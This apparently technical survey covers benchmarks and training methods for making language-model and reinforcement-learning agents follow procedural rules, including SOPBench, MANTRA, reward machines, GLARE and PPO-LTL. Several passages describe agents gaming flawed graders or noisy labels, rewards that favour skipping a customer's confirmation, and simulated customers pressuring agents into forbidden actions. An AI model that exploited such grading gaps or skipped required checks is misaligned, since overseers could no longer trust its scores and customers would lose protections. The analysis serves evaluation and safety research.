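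τ²-bench offers designers five kinds of check. Three of them concern the outcome: the final database, conditions such as "service is connected", and the facts told to the customer. The fourth looks for required actions anywhere in the run, regardless of order. The fifth is a plain-language statement about the conversation, such as "the agent diagnosed the cause of the issue". Telecom tasks use only conditions on the final state. The telecom policy contains step-by-step troubleshooting procedures, yet an agent that ignores them and gets the phone working by luck receives full marks. Passes in retail and airline likewise depend on the database and the facts communicated, according to *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026).

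Barres and colleagues also found that the simulated customers had an error rate of 40% in τ-bench's retail domain and 16% in telecom, with critical error rates of 12% and 6%. Small differences between retail scores therefore don't mean much.

*τ-Knowledge* (2026) makes the task harder by adding a banking domain in which the agent isn't given the policy and has to search 698 documents to find the rules and some of its tools. In July 2026, *Learning on the Job* reported that published success rates for frontier models were around 25% on a single attempt. Even with the necessary documents in their system message, the best models reached only about 40%, so finding the rules is only part of the difficulty. Models released since then may well do better.

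Banking scores still depend on outcomes. *AppSci-Bench* (November 2026) reuses the banking tasks and keeps their reward, which requires the right end state or action plus every necessary fact. It also measures whether the agent verified what it should have before acting, but this doesn't affect the reward. Another successor, τ³-Bench, has a field for plain-language assertions, which *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) uses as descriptions of the expected behavior. Such assertions can cover the steps an agent takes, but a person or another language model then has to judge whether a conversation fits them.

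### Checking the steps before an action

Li, Huang and colleagues (2025) built *AgentOrca*, a benchmark centred on the steps that must come before an action. It is now called SOPBench, after the standard operating procedures (SOPs) that companies write for their staff. The first version has 663 tasks in five domains: a bank, a motor vehicle department, a library, a healthcare provider and an online market.

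Each rule is written both as text in the agent's prompt and as code that the agent never sees. To schedule a driving test, for example, the agent must verify that the customer is at least 16 and has passed the knowledge test. An action may have a single condition, require all of several conditions, require any one of several, or have a chain of conditions that the agent must verify in a set order. The designers generate tasks by making different conditions true or false, so the agent should sometimes refuse.

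An attempt passes only if the code permitted every action the agent took, the final database matches the one that the coded rules produce, and the agent made all the required lookups before acting. The third check is needed because agents can guess. Most people who ask for a driving test are over 16, so an agent that never looks up the customer's age will usually be right, but it would pass only the first two checks. In the notation used earlier, the third check enforces formulas like ¬schedule W check_age.

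In early 2025, GPT-4o passed 69% of the tasks, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 49% and Gemini 2.0 Flash 42%. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 passed 92% in healthcare, the only domain where Li and colleagues could afford to test it. The most common error was failing to follow the required sequence of lookups. In healthcare, when a simulated customer kept trying to talk the agent into forbidden actions, GPT-4o's pass rate fell from 82% to 53% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 51% to 26%.

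These models are old, and the benchmark has since grown to seven domains and 167 tools in the current version of the paper, *SOPBench* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025). *Compile, Then Page* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, July 2026) tested six models on SOPBench with the rules rewritten as pseudo-code, a structured outline that resembles a computer program. The rewriting never significantly lowered a model's score, and it raised scores by up to 16 points where the original prose had worked poorly. Some failures on SOPBench therefore occur because the model fails to work out what the text requires, and a clearer manual could fix these without any training.

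### Real manuals and wrong arguments

Amazon's SOP-Bench is a separate benchmark with almost the same name. In *SOP-Bench*, Nandi, Datta and colleagues (2025) wanted to reproduce the messiness of industrial procedures, which often leave out what experienced staff already know. One example is a university clinic whose registration procedure tells staff to verify insurance in two different steps, without explaining how to do it or why it must be done twice.

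The first version of SOP-Bench has 1,811 tasks in ten domains, including hazardous goods, aircraft inspection and patient intake. Claude 3.5 Sonnet drafted the procedures, tools and data, and human experts checked them. The designers then made some tasks harder by adding irrelevant text to the procedures or extra tools that resembled the right ones. An agent using the model's built-in tool calling solved 27% of tasks on average, and one that writes out its reasoning before each action solved 48%. When the agents had many more tools than they needed, they called a wrong one nearly every time. *SOP-Bench* (2026), the version for the KDD conference, has more than 2,000 tasks in 12 domains, and human experts wrote its procedures.

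SOP-Bench grades runs with a program and takes the agent's tool calls into account, which should make it stricter than τ-bench. In *MENTOR*, however, Anand and colleagues report that SOP-Bench's evaluator accepts some incorrect runs because it doesn't check the relevant tool arguments. SOP-Bench scores may therefore be somewhat too high. A grader with this flaw could pass a run in which the agent called the refund tool after the confirmation tool, even if the two calls concerned different orders. Keeping one copy of a rule per order, as in the refund example, only works if the grader checks the arguments.

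### Generating the checks automatically

SOPBench requires someone to hand-code its rules for each new domain. Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026), several of whom later created MENTOR, tried to automate this work in *MANTRA*. A language model reads part of a manual and invents a task with concrete names and numbers, along with the checks that a compliant run must pass. The model also writes a separate description of the procedure, stating what must be true before each tool call and what changes afterwards.

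A solver, a program that searches for solutions to logical formulas, then looks for runs on which the checks and the description disagree. Suppose the manual requires the agent to consult an old inventory system before ordering new hardware. If the solver finds a run that passes every check even though the agent orders without consulting the system, either a check is missing or the description is too strict. The language model decides which one to repair, and the process repeats for up to five rounds. Of 703 generated tasks, 285 remained after this process and a final review by the researchers. Because the same model wrote both the checks and the description, both could in principle contain the same misreading of the manual, but the researchers found no case of this among the tasks they reviewed.

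The tasks come from six manuals. Three are the τ²-bench policies, one is an invented company handbook, and one explains how to be a doctor in the video game *Sneaky Sasquatch*. The sixth and longest is an airline cabin-safety manual of 16,644 words, with 148 tools.

Most of MANTRA's checks are small temporal formulas about particular calls. A check can require a call, forbid it, or specify the order of two calls. "After(refund, confirm)" passes if no refund occurs before the first confirmation, even if there is no refund at all, which is the formula ¬refund W confirm. "Follows(refund, confirm)" requires both calls to occur, but its formula needs only one refund with an earlier confirmation. The run "refund, confirm, refund" therefore passes even though the first refund was unconfirmed, and a designer who wants to exclude that run has to add an "after" check. Neither check can require a new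 confirmation for each refund, but because checks specify arguments, a designer can write a separate check for each customer order.

The researchers ran six fairly small models five times on every task, and none reached very high compliance. In telecom, GPT-5.4-mini did best, passing 57% of single attempts. Claude Haiku 4.5 and the open-weight GPT-OSS were about equal, at 50% and 48%. But Haiku passed 45% of the tasks on all five attempts and GPT-OSS only 29%, the sort of difference that single-attempt scores don't show. With 31 tasks, the gap could be partly luck.

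Anand and colleagues also sorted all 10,895 failed checks by cause:

| Cause of failure | Share |
|---|---|
| A required call never happened | 58% |
| The other call in an ordering check never happened | 18% |
| The agent made a forbidden call | 20% |
| The calls happened in the wrong order | 2% |
| Every option in an "either/or" check failed | 1% |

They conclude that the benchmark mainly measures whether agents make the right calls, not whether they make them in the right order. That is true of the calls, but the 2% figure understates how often agents break ordering rules. An agent that issues a refund without ever asking for confirmation has broken the ordering rule ¬refund W confirm, but this table would count the failure in the second row. Many of the forbidden calls also broke ordering rules, such as when the agent placed purchase orders without first checking the inventory.

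In one retail task, for example, a customer wanted to swap an item in an order that could no longer be changed. Qwen3.6, the strongest of the six models overall, made six lookups, found that out and changed nothing. Two smaller models looked up the order and immediately tried to modify it. If the tool rejects the change, all three runs end with the same database, so a grader that checks only the final state would score the careful agent the same as the careless ones.

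Anand and colleagues attribute Qwen3.6's success to a habit of reading before writing, and they suggest that prompting or fine-tuning could teach it to smaller models. In the retail and airline domains, Qwen3.6 never changed anything before making at least one lookup. This can't be the whole explanation, because Claude Haiku 4.5 and the small model Gemma 4 never did so in retail either, and they scored lower. In the swap task, the two models that failed had also made one lookup first. An agent needs to make the specific lookups the manual requires, so rewarding any early lookup would probably train the wrong behavior.

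Checks like these could serve directly as rewards. Li and colleagues propose turning their benchmark into a training environment that scores each step as it happens. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, finds that both training and evaluation are moving in this direction because a single pass or fail becomes less informative as tasks get longer. Chen, Wang and Qu also warn that training signals and tests may share mistaken assumptions about what counts as progress. For example, if a grader ignores the arguments in tool calls, an agent trained on it could learn to call the right tools on the wrong orders, and its score would improve on a test that uses the same grader.

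### Rules that the tests barely touch

Ordering rules have by far the best coverage, and most of them require the agent to look something up before acting. MANTRA can also express a rule that forbids a tool call once a different call has occurred. Required responses are easy to test in short tasks, where the designer knows in advance which reply or booking has to happen. The path-based tests less often cover confirmation by the customer, even though the refund example and the inbox case both require it. MANTRA reads only tool calls, so it can't check whether the customer gave the explicit "yes" in conversation that the shop requires.

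These tests mostly lack rules that stay in force until somebody lifts them, such as a legal hold on a folder. MANTRA's language has no "until", and SOPBench focuses on conditions that the agent must verify just before it acts.

None of the tests has a real deadline. The τ-bench airline policy lets customers cancel any booking within 24 hours, but it fixes the current time at 3 pm on 15 May 2024, so the agent only has to compare two timestamps and never has to track time as it works. Actual manuals contain many deadlines. For example, the clinic procedure in the SOP-Bench paper tells staff to verify insurance three to seven days before the appointment.

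The runs are also short. τ-bench stops an agent after 30 actions, and MANTRA limits its solver to runs of at most 16 steps, because most tasks need only a few and longer runs take much more time to check. τ-bench also keeps the policy in the system message throughout, where compaction is least likely to remove it. An agent with a high score on these tests could therefore still lose an instruction partway through a longer task, as Yue's did. The compaction experiments test for this, but with one standing instruction at a time rather than a whole manual.

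## Reward machines: rewards that remember what has happened

A program that checks a trace can also supply rewards during training, and reward machines are the usual way to specify rewards that depend on earlier events. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2018) introduced them in *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning*, for agents that move around small simulated worlds. In reinforcement learning, the agent normally gets a number after each action and has to discover by trial what earned it, even though somebody has already programmed the reward. Toro Icarte and colleagues proposed writing the reward in a form whose structure the learning algorithm can use.

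### States, arrows and payments

The longer journal version, by Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, tidies up the definition. A reward machine consists of

- a finite set of states U, with a start state u₀,
- a set of terminal states F, which end the task (F may be empty if the task never ends),
- a transition function δ_u, which takes the current state and the events that have just occurred and returns the next state,
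- a reward function δ_r, which determines the payment for the step.

The labelling function determines the events from the situation before an action, the action itself and the situation after it. In a "simple" reward machine, the reward is a number that depends only on the machine's state and the events. In the general version, each machine state has its own reward function, so the reward can also depend on details such as how hard a robot pushes with its joints.

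*Do It for HER* (Olivieri, Gianola and colleagues, 2026) points out that an automaton built from an LTLf formula is a simple reward machine that gives a reward of either 0 or 1. Designers can also draw a machine directly, with loops and graded rewards, without writing a formula. Reward machines have the same limits as any finite automaton. For instance, they can't base a reward on how many times the agent has visited a place unless the count has a maximum. Some later work uses the name more loosely, including SafeGen-LLM, where it refers to a program that scores plans.

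### Coffee without broken decorations

The running example in both papers is an office drawn as a grid of squares. The agent moves north, south, east or west. It picks up coffee by entering a coffee square, delivers it by entering the office, and breaks any decoration it steps on. The task is to bring coffee to the office without breaking anything, and the journal version's machine for it has two working states and an end:

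| Current state | Event | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| no coffee | coffee | has coffee | 0 |
| no coffee | decoration | ended | 0 |
| has coffee | office, and no decoration | ended | 1 |
| has coffee | decoration | ended | 0 |
| either | anything else | unchanged | 0 |

Here is a run of five moves in which the agent wanders into the office too early:

| Move | Square entered | State afterwards | Reward |
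|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | office | no coffee | 0 |
| 2 | empty | no coffee | 0 |
| 3 | coffee | has coffee | 0 |
| 4 | empty | has coffee | 0 |
| 5 | office | ended | 1 |

The agent enters the same square on moves 1 and 5 but earns a reward only on the second visit. If it had stepped on a decoration on move 5, the machine would have ended the task with a reward of 0.

In the 2018 machine, the delivery arrow required only "office", so an agent that delivered coffee and broke a decoration in the same step would have collected the full reward. This made no difference on this map, because no square holds both an office and a decoration, but the journal version added "and no decoration" to the condition.

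### Why the learner needs the machine's state

The best move from the empty square on move 4 is towards the office if the agent has coffee and towards the coffee if it doesn't. An agent that sees only its square has to choose the same way in both situations.

As with the refund rule, we can fix this by pairing the square with the machine's state, which turns the task into an ordinary Markov decision process. Standard algorithms then apply, along with any guarantees they have. Toro Icarte and colleagues show that a policy earns the same expected reward in the paired problem as in the original one. The paired problem is larger, though, because the learner must consider every combination of square and machine state.

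In the gridworld, the software gives the agent the machine's current state. A language model agent usually has to work this out from the conversation, and rewards may not be enough to teach it how. *When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026) tested this on a model with 3 billion parameters, using a hidden automaton that keeps a running count modulo 5 and is presented as ordinary tool calls and results. Before training, a simple classifier could identify the automaton's state from the model's internal activations with 61% accuracy, compared with 20% for guessing, so the activations already contained some of the information. But over 300 rounds of reward training, repeated with three random seeds, the reward never trended upwards. The model learned what each step required locally but not the count. This was a preliminary test of one low-compute training method, related to GRPO, and a method that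 uses more compute might do better. Still, the result is a reason to have the software write the machine's state into the agent's input, for example as a line that reads "refund confirmed: no".

### Several lessons from one move

Q-learning, the basic method in these papers, keeps an estimate for each state and action of how much reward the agent can expect if it takes that action in that state and acts well afterwards. The estimate discounts later rewards by a factor γ per step. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives one step later counts as 0.9.

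On move 1 of the example run, the agent entered the office without coffee and earned nothing. Ordinary Q-learning records only that. But the software has both the reward machine and the label "office", so it can also calculate that the same move in the state "has coffee" would have earned a reward of 1 and ended the task. It adds this imaginary experience to the training data alongside the real one, so the agent learns how to deliver coffee before it has ever held any.

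The journal version calls this method "counterfactual experiences for reward machines". The 2018 method, Q-learning for reward machines, works the same way but keeps a separate set of estimates for each machine state. In the 2018 paper's example, an agent learns three tasks at once, with machines of 4, 4 and 5 states, so every move updates 13 sets of estimates. An agent that happens to enter the office while patrolling also gets better at delivering coffee and mail. Both methods eventually reach an optimal policy if the estimates are stored in a table and the agent keeps trying every action in every state.

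The trick works because a step on the office floor has the same result whether or not the agent is carrying coffee. This isn't true in every environment. Levina, Pappas and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Unordered Tasks*, give the example of boxes that vanish from the map once the agent collects them, which makes some of the imaginary experiences false.

Replay is even harder with conversations, because a customer who has confirmed a refund writes different messages from one who hasn't, and those messages are the model's input. To replay an unconfirmed refund as a confirmed one, the software would have to rewrite the conversation as well as the label. Replay also needs an algorithm that can learn from other data, whereas GRPO learns from attempts that the current model has just made. So the technique behind most of the gains in the original experiments has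 no obvious counterpart for language model agents trained with GRPO.

### Paying before the job is done

The coffee machine pays nothing until the delivery, and an agent moving at random may take a very long time to deliver anything. Reward shaping adds payments along the way. The form used here changes each reward to

r′ = r + γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state)

where Φ, the potential, is a number attached to each state. Whatever the potentials are, this formula leaves the best policies unchanged, provided that all terminal states have the same potential.

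Toro Icarte and colleagues compute the potentials from the machine alone, by pretending that the agent can trigger any event at will. With γ = 0.9, the state "has coffee" is then worth 1, because a single event earns the reward, and "no coffee" is worth 0.9. The potentials are the negatives of these values, −1 and −0.9, and the terminal state gets 0. On the five-move run they give:

| Move | Event | Original reward | Shaped reward |
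|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | office, without coffee | 0 | 0.09 |
| 2 | none | 0 | 0.09 |
| 3 | coffee | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | none | 0 | 0.10 |
| 5 | office, with coffee | 1 | 2 |

These rewards look strange because the agent gets less for fetching the coffee than for standing around. Its only incentive to fetch the coffee is the slightly higher reward at each step afterwards. The agent also gets 0.9 for breaking a decoration when it has no coffee and 1.0 when it does. The journal version acknowledges that this is unfortunate and attributes it to the requirement that good and bad endings have equal potentials.

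Discounting prevents an agent from gaining by chasing the extra rewards, because it makes their total the same for every course of action. The shaped rewards of any course of action, discounted and added up from the start, come to the original total plus 0.9. An agent that breaks a decoration or loiters forever gets 0.9, while one that makes the five-move delivery gets 0.9 + 0.9⁴, or about 1.56.

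If a trainer added up the shaped rewards without discounting them, this protection would disappear. An agent that did nothing for 30 moves would score 2.7, more than the 2.28 for the five-move delivery. Anyone who combines shaped rewards into a single score per attempt, as basic GRPO requires, has to apply the same discount first.

### The original experiments

The 2018 paper tested its method in three simulated worlds. The method found optimal policies in cases where hierarchical methods, which learn a separate skill for each subtask, converged on worse ones. The journal version extended these tests. Its baseline was a learner that receives the machine's state but doesn't replay experiences.

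In the office, agents learned four tasks together, in 60 independent trials. Those with counterfactual replay quickly learned to do all four optimally, far outperforming the baseline. A hierarchical learner improved faster at first but settled on a worse policy, because it considers only the next subtask. For example, it walks to the nearest coffee square even when another one is closer to the office. In a larger world modelled on Minecraft, with ten tasks such as getting iron and wood and then using a factory to build a bridge, the baseline's rewards were so rare that the paper calls Q-learning alone hopeless.

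In one experiment, a simulated robot with six joints had to run back and forth between two points for 1,000 steps. It completed about nine laps with replay and about six with the hierarchical learner. The standard algorithm without either was no better than random, even after 30 million steps and more than three days of computation. The hierarchical learner did better on a second task, a straight run past a series of markers, which it finished in under 90 steps. Replay took 120 steps in some runs and was unreliable, since replaying experience as if the machine were in other states doesn't help much when only the last state gives a reward.

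Shaping sped up Q-learning in the two gridworlds, with and without replay, but made every method worse in a world of moving balls. Replay and hierarchical learning need more computation per step than the baseline.

These results are good evidence that reward machines speed up learning. They are weaker evidence about rule-keeping, because the gridworld results are averages of reward per step, and a low average can come from broken decorations or from slow deliveries. The designers also made rule-keeping easier for the hierarchical learner by leaving out any skill whose outcome was a broken decoration.

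### Subtasks in any order

A reward machine that tracks a checklist needs a state for every set of items the agent might have finished. If the agent can finish N items in any order, there are 2^N states and N! possible orders. Eight items give 256 states and 40,320 orders.

Levina and colleagues address this problem using a task in which an agent must collect boxes and bring them to a station. The designer writes a compact machine with a counter for the boxes still to be collected. The learner can't use this machine directly, because one state stands for several stages of the job, and what the agent learns at one stage would overwrite what it learned at another. Software therefore expands it into a machine whose states each carry an agenda, the list of remaining subtasks, and merges equivalent states. Finally, it splits each state with several open subtasks into one "coupled" state per subtask,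 and the agent occupies all of these at once.

The splitting ensures that each coupled state concerns exactly one subtask. The agent learns one skill per subtask, so eight boxes require eight box-collecting skills and one for reaching the station. A second layer of learning chooses the order of the subtasks by estimating how many steps each choice would leave to finish the job. In a two-box example, starting with box 2 leaves 10 steps and starting with box 1 leaves 12, so the agent goes for box 2 first. This layer still keeps one number for every state of the coupled machine, but updating a number takes little compute.

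A skill learned in isolation can make the next subtask harder. For example, the running robot may reach one marker at full speed and then need a long time to turn around. Levina and colleagues therefore adjust the reward for each subtask according to the length of the whole run. When they removed this adjustment, the agent settled on worse solutions.

In tests, the coupled method learned an optimal policy for both two and eight boxes. Ordinary reward machines ran out of memory above five boxes, partly because the unfolding creates duplicate states for different orders. Only the coupled method got the running robot to visit four positions in any order. Its running time grew linearly with the number of subtasks, while the earlier replay and hierarchical methods' running times grew exponentially.

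The explosion in the number of combined states is a smaller problem for a program that only scores traces, because it can run one small machine per checklist item side by side. GRPO also doesn't use a table of estimates that would need an entry for every combination.

### A foundation model writes the machine

Until recently an expert had to design each machine and program its labelling function by hand. *Using Large Language Models to Automate and Expedite Reinforcement Learning* (2024) had a language model write the automaton, and revised the prompt whenever the agent's experience contradicted that automaton. In *ARM-FM*, Creus Castanver, Mohamed and colleagues (2025) automated the labelling function as well.

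A foundation model, a large general-purpose model such as GPT-4o, receives a description of the task and a picture of the environment. It writes the machine, Python code that detects the events, and a short instruction for each machine state, such as "pick up a blue key". A second model criticizes the draft over several rounds, and a person can approve or correct it. The machine is then used to train a separate agent, a fairly small neural network that is not a language model. At every step, the agent's input includes a numerical encoding of the current instruction, which indicates the machine's state. The agent's reward is the environment's reward plus the machine's.

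Reward machines helped most where rewards were rare. In three hard gridworld puzzles with locked doors and hidden keys, the agent with a reward machine scored nearly perfectly, while an ordinary learner, a learner with an added curiosity reward, and a language model acting directly all made no progress. In a Minecraft-like world that rewards only the final diamond, the agent consistently collected the wood, stone, iron and diamond in turn, while the same algorithm without a reward machine made minimal progress. These results are averages over three random seeds, but differences this large are unlikely to be luck.

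An agent learning up to ten tasks at once needed both the machine's rewards and the encoded instructions to maintain its success rate. With both, it could also solve a new task made of familiar subtasks without further training, because an instruction such as "pick up a blue key" has nearly the same encoding in every task.

It is less clear how often the foundation model gets the machine right. Creus Castanver and colleagues had open-weight models write specifications for 1,000 tasks and found that larger models were correct much more often, but another language model judged correctness, so the scores reflect that model's judgments. Some models were better at one part of the specification than the other. Mistral-Small, for example, produced valid machines more reliably than correct labelling code. Errors in the labelling code are worrying because a person who inspects the drawing of the machine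 won't see them.

### GLARE: automata that score a language model's run

In ARM-FM, the language model writes the reward and another network learns from it. *GLARE*, an ICML 2026 paper, trains the language model agent itself. It extracts events from a run as discrete symbols, translates these into LTL formulas, and compiles the formulas into deterministic automata. The automata produce rewards as the agent's run moves them from state to state. The full title describes the automata as "group-level", which presumably refers to the group of attempts that GRPO compares.

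GLARE's test environment is ALFWorld, a set of household chores played entirely in text. *Masked Diffusion Language Models are Strong and Steerable Text-Based World Models* (2026) describes how the agent, placed in a room with cabinets, drawers and counters, completes six types of task using commands such as "take", "open", "clean" and "heat". ALFWorld has 3,553 training games and a standard test set of 140 similar games.

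An automaton can reward partial progress. Suppose an agent has to put a clean mug in a cupboard, which we could write as F(take ∧ X F(clean ∧ X F place)), and it fails in all four of its attempts. In the first it takes and cleans the mug, in the next two it only takes it, and in the last it never finds it. All-or-nothing scoring would give every attempt 0, so GRPO would have nothing to learn from. If the automaton instead gives a reward of 1/3 for each completed step, the scores are 2/3, 1/3, 1/3 and 0, and the model learns to do more of what it did in the first attempt.

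Programmers can write such partial credit by hand. In the ALFWorld setup described above, the agent earns 0.03 if it only takes an object, 0.25 if it takes and places one, and 0.35 if it also cleans, heats or cools it. This was necessary to stop small models from looking around the room without touching anything. But somebody has to choose these numbers for each new environment. A language model judge avoids that work by reading the run and grading it, but according to GLARE, such judges are expensive and can score long runs inconsistently.

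GLARE reports a success rate on ALFWorld 12.1% higher than plain GRPO's. It also reports an 8.1% improvement over language model judges, while using 15% of their compute. It is unclear from the abstract whether these gains are relative or in percentage points. If plain GRPO solved 70% of the games, a gain of 12.1 points would mean about 82%, and a relative gain of 12.1% would mean about 78%.

With more training, plain GRPO might have caught up. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) trained a small model on reasoning problems and gave every method the same budget. One reward for intermediate steps beat plain GRPO after the same number of training updates but ended 14.3 percentage points behind after the same number of generated tokens. None of the four such rewards it tested beat GRPO at equal training time. Most of the extra computation went into sampling continuations to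 score each step, which an automaton doesn't need, so GLARE should do better in this comparison. But doubling GRPO's initial learning rate brought it within half a point of the early gains from the extra rewards, so a fair test of GLARE would include that control.

GLARE's result is also about success at chores. ALFWorld has no manual and nothing for the agent to violate, so the gain shows that automata can guide a language model through a sequence of steps, but not whether they can teach it to leave something alone.

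### Fool's gold

A reward machine tracks events correctly only if its labelling function detects them correctly. In *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) give the example of a robot that must dig up gold and take it to a depot. Some squares contain iron pyrite, which looks like gold but is worthless. The robot can only estimate the chance that a square holds gold, and at one pyrite square its estimate is 60%.

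The simplest approach treats a square as gold if the estimated chance of gold there is above 50%. If the robot digs at a square that this rule mislabels, its copy of the machine moves to "has gold" and stays there, so a single mistaken label corrupts every later step. The robot then walks to the depot and earns nothing.

Keeping a probability for each machine state, which seems more careful, can also mislead the robot. If it digs three times at a square that contains only pyrite and treats each dig as new evidence, its belief that it has gold rises from 60% to 84% and then to 94%. In an earlier study, *Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL* (2022), agents usually exploited labelling errors this way, by digging repeatedly in the same place. Li and colleagues' best solution is to train a model that estimates the machine's state from the whole history, so it can account for the fact that repeated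 looks at one square share the same error.

Refund confirmations raise similar difficulties. Suppose a labelling function gives a 60% chance that "sure, whatever" is a confirmation. Asking the same customer the same vague question three times doesn't raise the chance to 94%, because the answers aren't independent. The robot also had an advantage over a language model agent in training, since its rewards came from the true labels and only its own picture of the situation was faulty. If a refund trainer uses a language model to read the chat, the faulty labels also determine the reward, and training reinforces any behaviour that the labeller mislabels in the agent's favour.

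Parac and Nodari (2026) offer a partial remedy in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*. They learn the machine itself from noisy event records, relying most on records with little uncertainty, and get results comparable to those of hand-made machines. Olivieri and colleagues offer another, replacing much of the hand-written labelling code with explicit conditions that a solver checks, such as "the object's ID is H123 and its weight is below 10". Conditions like this would suit tool calls well, because the arguments contain amounts and order numbers, but they don't help decide what a customer meant.

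### Rewarding progress without forbidding anything

Even with perfect labels, a reward machine prevents violations only as far as its rewards discourage them. The coffee machine gives 0 for breaking a decoration, the same as for an ordinary step, and then ends the task. The agent loses only the reward it might have received for a delivery, so it may risk breaking a decoration to avoid a delay. If the floor is slippery, for example, a short route of six moves might carry a 10% risk of breaking a decoration on the last move, while the safe route takes ten moves. With γ = 0.9, the short route is worth 0.9 × 0.9⁵, or 0.53, and the safe one 0.9⁹, or 0.39. The best policy under this machine therefore takes the short route, although the task forbids ever stepping on a decoration.

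In office work, a reward machine can favor an agent that skips a required confirmation over one that asks for it. Suppose the machine gives a reward of 0.5 for opening the right order and another 0.5 for issuing the refund. An agent that does both without asking for confirmation gets 1. An agent that opens the order, asks, is told "no" and stops gets 0.5, so GRPO would reinforce the first attempt and discourage the second.

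Adding the rule ¬refund W confirm gives the designer no further progress to reward, because the rule's automaton starts in an accepting state and the event that matters most is the one that breaks the rule. The designer therefore has to subtract reward for a violation. A deduction of 0.3 is too small, since the unconfirmed refund still scores 0.7 and beats the careful attempt. The deduction must exceed 0.5 before stopping becomes the better choice.

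The difference between rewarding steps and forbidding them is easy to miss when both are specified in the same temporal logic. *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (Adalat and Belardinelli) uses a version of LTLf with graded truth values to generate frequent rewards, which again help the agent reach a goal. Other methods treat prohibitions separately. PPO-LTL turns violations of LTL rules into penalties, and *Reward Shaping and Action Masking for Compositional Tasks* (2026) combines a shaped reward with a mask that prevents the agent from choosing some actions.

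## PPO-LTL: temporal rules as constraints during training

To make an agent follow a temporal rule, a designer can subtract reward for each violation, or leave the reward unchanged, track violations separately, and require them to stay below a limit. Subtracting reward is simpler, but as the previous section's refund example showed, the deduction must exceed what the agent gains by breaking the rule, and that gain can vary.

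Suppose a refund agent gets a reward of 1 for each completed refund and loses 0.2 if it skips the customer's confirmation. If 30% of customers never answer when asked, and so get no refund, asking earns an average of 0.7 per case and skipping earns 0.8, so training teaches the agent to skip. The deduction would have to exceed 0.3 to reverse this, or 0.5 if half the customers didn't answer. *SafeDojo* (2026), which trains a robot controller, identifies this as the weakness of fixed penalties, since training can keep favoring high-reward runs that break the limit.

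With a separate cost, the designer only decides how many violations are tolerable, say unconfirmed refunds in at most 5% of cases. The training software then looks for the deduction, called a Lagrange multiplier and written λ. After each round it adds to λ some fraction of the difference between the violation rate and the limit. Here is the refund agent with a fraction of 0.1 and a starting λ of 0.2, assuming that it always picks the better-paid option:

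| Round | λ | Skipping is worth | Asking is worth | Agent's choice | Change in λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.800 | 0.700 | skip | +0.095 |
| 2 | 0.295 | 0.705 | 0.700 | skip | +0.095 |
| 3 | 0.390 | 0.610 | 0.700 | ask | −0.005 |
| … | falling | rising | 0.700 | ask | −0.005 |
| 22 | 0.295 | 0.705 | 0.700 | skip | +0.095 |

From round 2 on, the agent skips in one round out of twenty, which is the 5% the designer allowed. A real policy changes gradually, so the swings are milder. *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* dampens them with a controller that responds to the current excess and the excess accumulated so far.

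The limit applies to an average. An office might accept that 5% of replies are late, but not that 5% of deletions go ahead without approval. If the designer sets the limit to zero, λ never falls, because the violation rate can't be below zero. Even then, the agent may break the rule many times before λ is high enough. Bozkurt, Belta and Lin (2025), in *Accelerated Learning with Linear Temporal Logic Using Differentiable Simulation*, also object that adding up costs requires assigning a number to each kind of harm, which is hard to do.

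### From a rule to a cost

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) present PPO-LTL in *Integrating LTL Constraints into PPO for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. It applies this scheme to rules written in LTL. Its control agents are fairly small neural networks, not language models, and they turn sensor readings into movements of a simulated robot or car.

One rule, for a robot on a floor with colored zones, is "avoid blue until green", which we can write as ¬blue U green. Another is that the car must never collide, written G ¬collision. As with the refund rules, a formula may not match what its writer intended. Zhang and colleagues offer G(intersection → F green) as a traffic rule, but a car that runs a red light satisfies it as long as the light turns green later.

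The software compiles each formula into an automaton. The LTLf automata described earlier accept or reject a run when it ends, but ordinary LTL describes runs that never end. A Büchi automaton therefore accepts a run if the run visits an accepting state infinitely often. For G F backup, the automaton enters its accepting state at every backup, so it accepts exactly the runs in which backups keep occurring forever.

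Some formulas, such as F G p ("from some point on, always p"), require the automaton to guess when that point has come. Zhang and colleagues use limit-deterministic Büchi automata, which confine the guessing to an initial part. At any time the automaton may jump from there into a second part, where the events fully determine each move and any step without p leads to rejection. *LTL-Constrained Policy Optimization with Cycle Experience Replay* (Shah, Voloshin and colleagues, 2025) uses the same kind of automaton and makes the jump an extra action that the agent can choose.

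During training, a monitor runs each automaton alongside the simulation. When a step violates a rule, the monitor issues a penalty weighted by how serious the designer considers that rule. No single step violates a goal such as "eventually reach the destination", so the monitor issues a penalty at every step until the agent arrives. For the complaint rule, the agent would receive a penalty for every step spent in the state "reply owed". This gives earlier feedback but also changes the rule, because the original formula allows any delay.

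The training problem is to

maximize J_R(θ) subject to J_C(θ) ≤ d,

where θ stands for the network's parameters, J_R for the expected reward, J_C for the expected cost and d for the limit. The Lagrangian combines them into one quantity:

L(θ, λ) = J_R(θ) − λ(J_C(θ) − d)

Training alternates between two updates. First, PPO adjusts the policy using the mixed advantage

A_mix = A_r − Σ_k λ_k A_c^(k)

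where A_r estimates how much more reward an action brings than the average action, and A_c^(k) does the same for the cost of rule k. Then the software updates each multiplier:

λ_k ← max(0, λ_k + α(J_C^(k) − d_k))

The refund table uses this update with α = 0.1 and d = 0.05. In the driving tests, the network also receives the automaton's state as input.

Zhang and colleagues prove that training approaches the neighborhood of a stationary point, where small changes to the policy no longer improve the Lagrangian. A policy at a stationary point can still break the rules, so the proof doesn't quite support their conclusion that PPO-LTL can stably reduce violations. The bound on the neighborhood's size also includes terms that don't shrink with more training.

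### What the experiments measured

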